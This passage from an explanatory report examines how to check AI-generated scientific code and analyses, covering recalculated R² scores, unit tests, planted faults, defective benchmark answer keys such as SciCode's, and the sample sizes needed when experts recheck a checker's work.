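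Reading or rewriting the script will not reveal that the predictions are unsound. *Autonomous Analysis of Thermoelectric Materials Big Data by Multi-Agentic AI* (2026) describes a check of 100 analyses by AI agents. The researchers recalculated R², a measure of how well predictions fit the data, wherever usable predictions existed, and accepted differences of up to 0.005. They also recorded whether each set of predictions included the model's training data. A model can get an excellent R² on data it trained on, and the recalculated score will still match the reported one.

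Logs show that training and testing took place, and their learning curves can reveal that a run stopped early or behaved strangely. But according to Hicsonmez and colleagues, logs don't rule out data leakage or a program that looks up the answers by each example's ID number. Authors could also forge the prediction files.

### Unit tests and planted errors

A unit test runs a small part of a program on an input with a known answer. It is easy to repeat and can catch a bug that every rerun of the full program would reproduce, but only if someone thought to test the relevant case. All 110 faulty programs in Dong's study of general-purpose code had passed the tests that came with the task. Some tests don't need a known answer. For example, changing the batch size to see whether the output changes exposed the Conformer bugs.

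AI models can write many tests quickly, but the tests may share the mistakes in the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes research in which tests written by language models mostly checked for the kinds of errors such models make, rather than other errors that people make. Dong also found that agreement among AI-written tests was a poor indicator of whether they were correct. Dong's procedure kept a program's failure on one of these tests only if the program also failed most of several independently generated sets of tests. Even so, 12.2% of the failures it kept came from wrong tests, far above the 2% limit Dong had set in advance.

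A checker can be tested by planting errors for it to find. Harlan Mills proposed in 1972 that programmers add known faults to software before someone tests it. If the tester finds 6 of 10 planted faults and 12 real ones, the estimated number of real faults is 12 × 10/6, or 20. This assumes that planted faults are as hard to find as real ones, but Briand and colleagues cite a textbook's claim that planted faults are much easier to find.

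Dong's data show how large the resulting mistake could be. In eight readings, the auditor flagged 90 of 92 programs with planted faults, but only 33 of 110 with natural ones. Someone who estimated its recall from the planted faults would get 98%, and would then estimate that 34 programs had natural faults instead of 110. The two groups involved different tasks, which might explain part of the gap. Planted errors can still show that a checker is bad, because one that misses obvious planted errors can't be trusted to find subtler ones.

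### When the answer key is wrong

Tests and planted errors also depend on someone knowing the right answer. For *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) had specialists examine all 65 test problems in SciCode, the benchmark behind Dong's scientific-code results. The specialists found 263 defects, 192 of which could cause the benchmark to reject a correct solution. The team dropped one problem that had no verifiable answer, and those 192 defects affected 91% of the remaining problems.

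Many of the rejected solutions followed a valid convention that the task had not ruled out. In one matrix calculation, the last step could leave a sign positive or negative without affecting the final product, but the answer key accepted only one sign. Other keys contained wrong numbers or required more precision than the method could provide. About 78% of the defects that caused correct solutions to be rejected took specialist knowledge of physics or mathematics to recognise.

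After the corrections, 12 models solved 84–98% of individual steps, up from 45–60%. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 58.2% to 98.3%. Before the audit, a reader could easily have concluded that even the best models wrote wrong scientific code almost half the time.

These defects also affect CrossAudit's figures. Dong excluded any step that none of the three attempts had passed, which should have removed the tests that no program could satisfy, but some of the 81 programs labelled faulty may still be correct. If 20 of them were, and the auditor flagged them at the same 19.8% rate as other correct programs, its real recall would be about 75% instead of 61.7%. The true number of wrong labels is unknown.

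Benchmarks other than SciCode also have faulty answer keys. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, 2025) describes ambiguous questions, wrong answers and grading faults across nine widely used benchmarks. One grader would accept "4" but reject "4.00". Checking every question by hand takes a lot of work, since a single benchmark can have 14,000. Truong's team assumed that each benchmark measures one underlying ability and flagged the questions whose results did not fit that pattern. Experts confirmed up to 84% of the flagged questions as flawed. The method helps experts focus on questions that are likely to be flawed, but it could miss a wrong answer in the key that most models also give.

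### Rechecking a random sample

The most direct way to learn how many errors a checker misses is to have experts recheck a random sample of the work it cleared. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure how accurate AI judges are and identify the mistakes they share.

It takes a large sample to show that a checker is good, though a small one can be enough to show that it is bad. If experts recheck 30 cleared papers and find nothing wrong, the share of faulty papers among all those cleared could still be almost 10%, at the 95% confidence level. With 100 papers, that limit falls to about 3%. Benjamin and Lawrence spent 16 to 20 hours between them on one paper. At that pace, 100 papers would take 1,600 to 2,000 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work for one person.

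Experts also miss errors. In the AI Replication Games, human-only teams found only about 22% of the known coding errors in seven hours. If experts caught 22% of the faulty papers in a sample, finding none in 100 would be compatible with about 13% being faulty. Experts should catch more with extra time, the logs and working code, but the checks would cost more.

A random sample can also supply the base rate that Bayes' rule requires. An alternative is to work backwards from the share of items that the checker flags:

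base rate = (share flagged − f) / (r − f)

If the SciCode auditor flagged 28% of a new set of programs, its measured rates would imply that about 20% of them were faulty. But if its false-positive rate on the new set were 25% instead of 19.8%, the same calculation would give only 8%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a study of content moderation, warns that error rates from a sample chosen for convenience can make this calculation wrong. Applying a published recall figure to a different kind of research code carries the same risk, so at least part of the expert sample should come from the work that the checker will judge.
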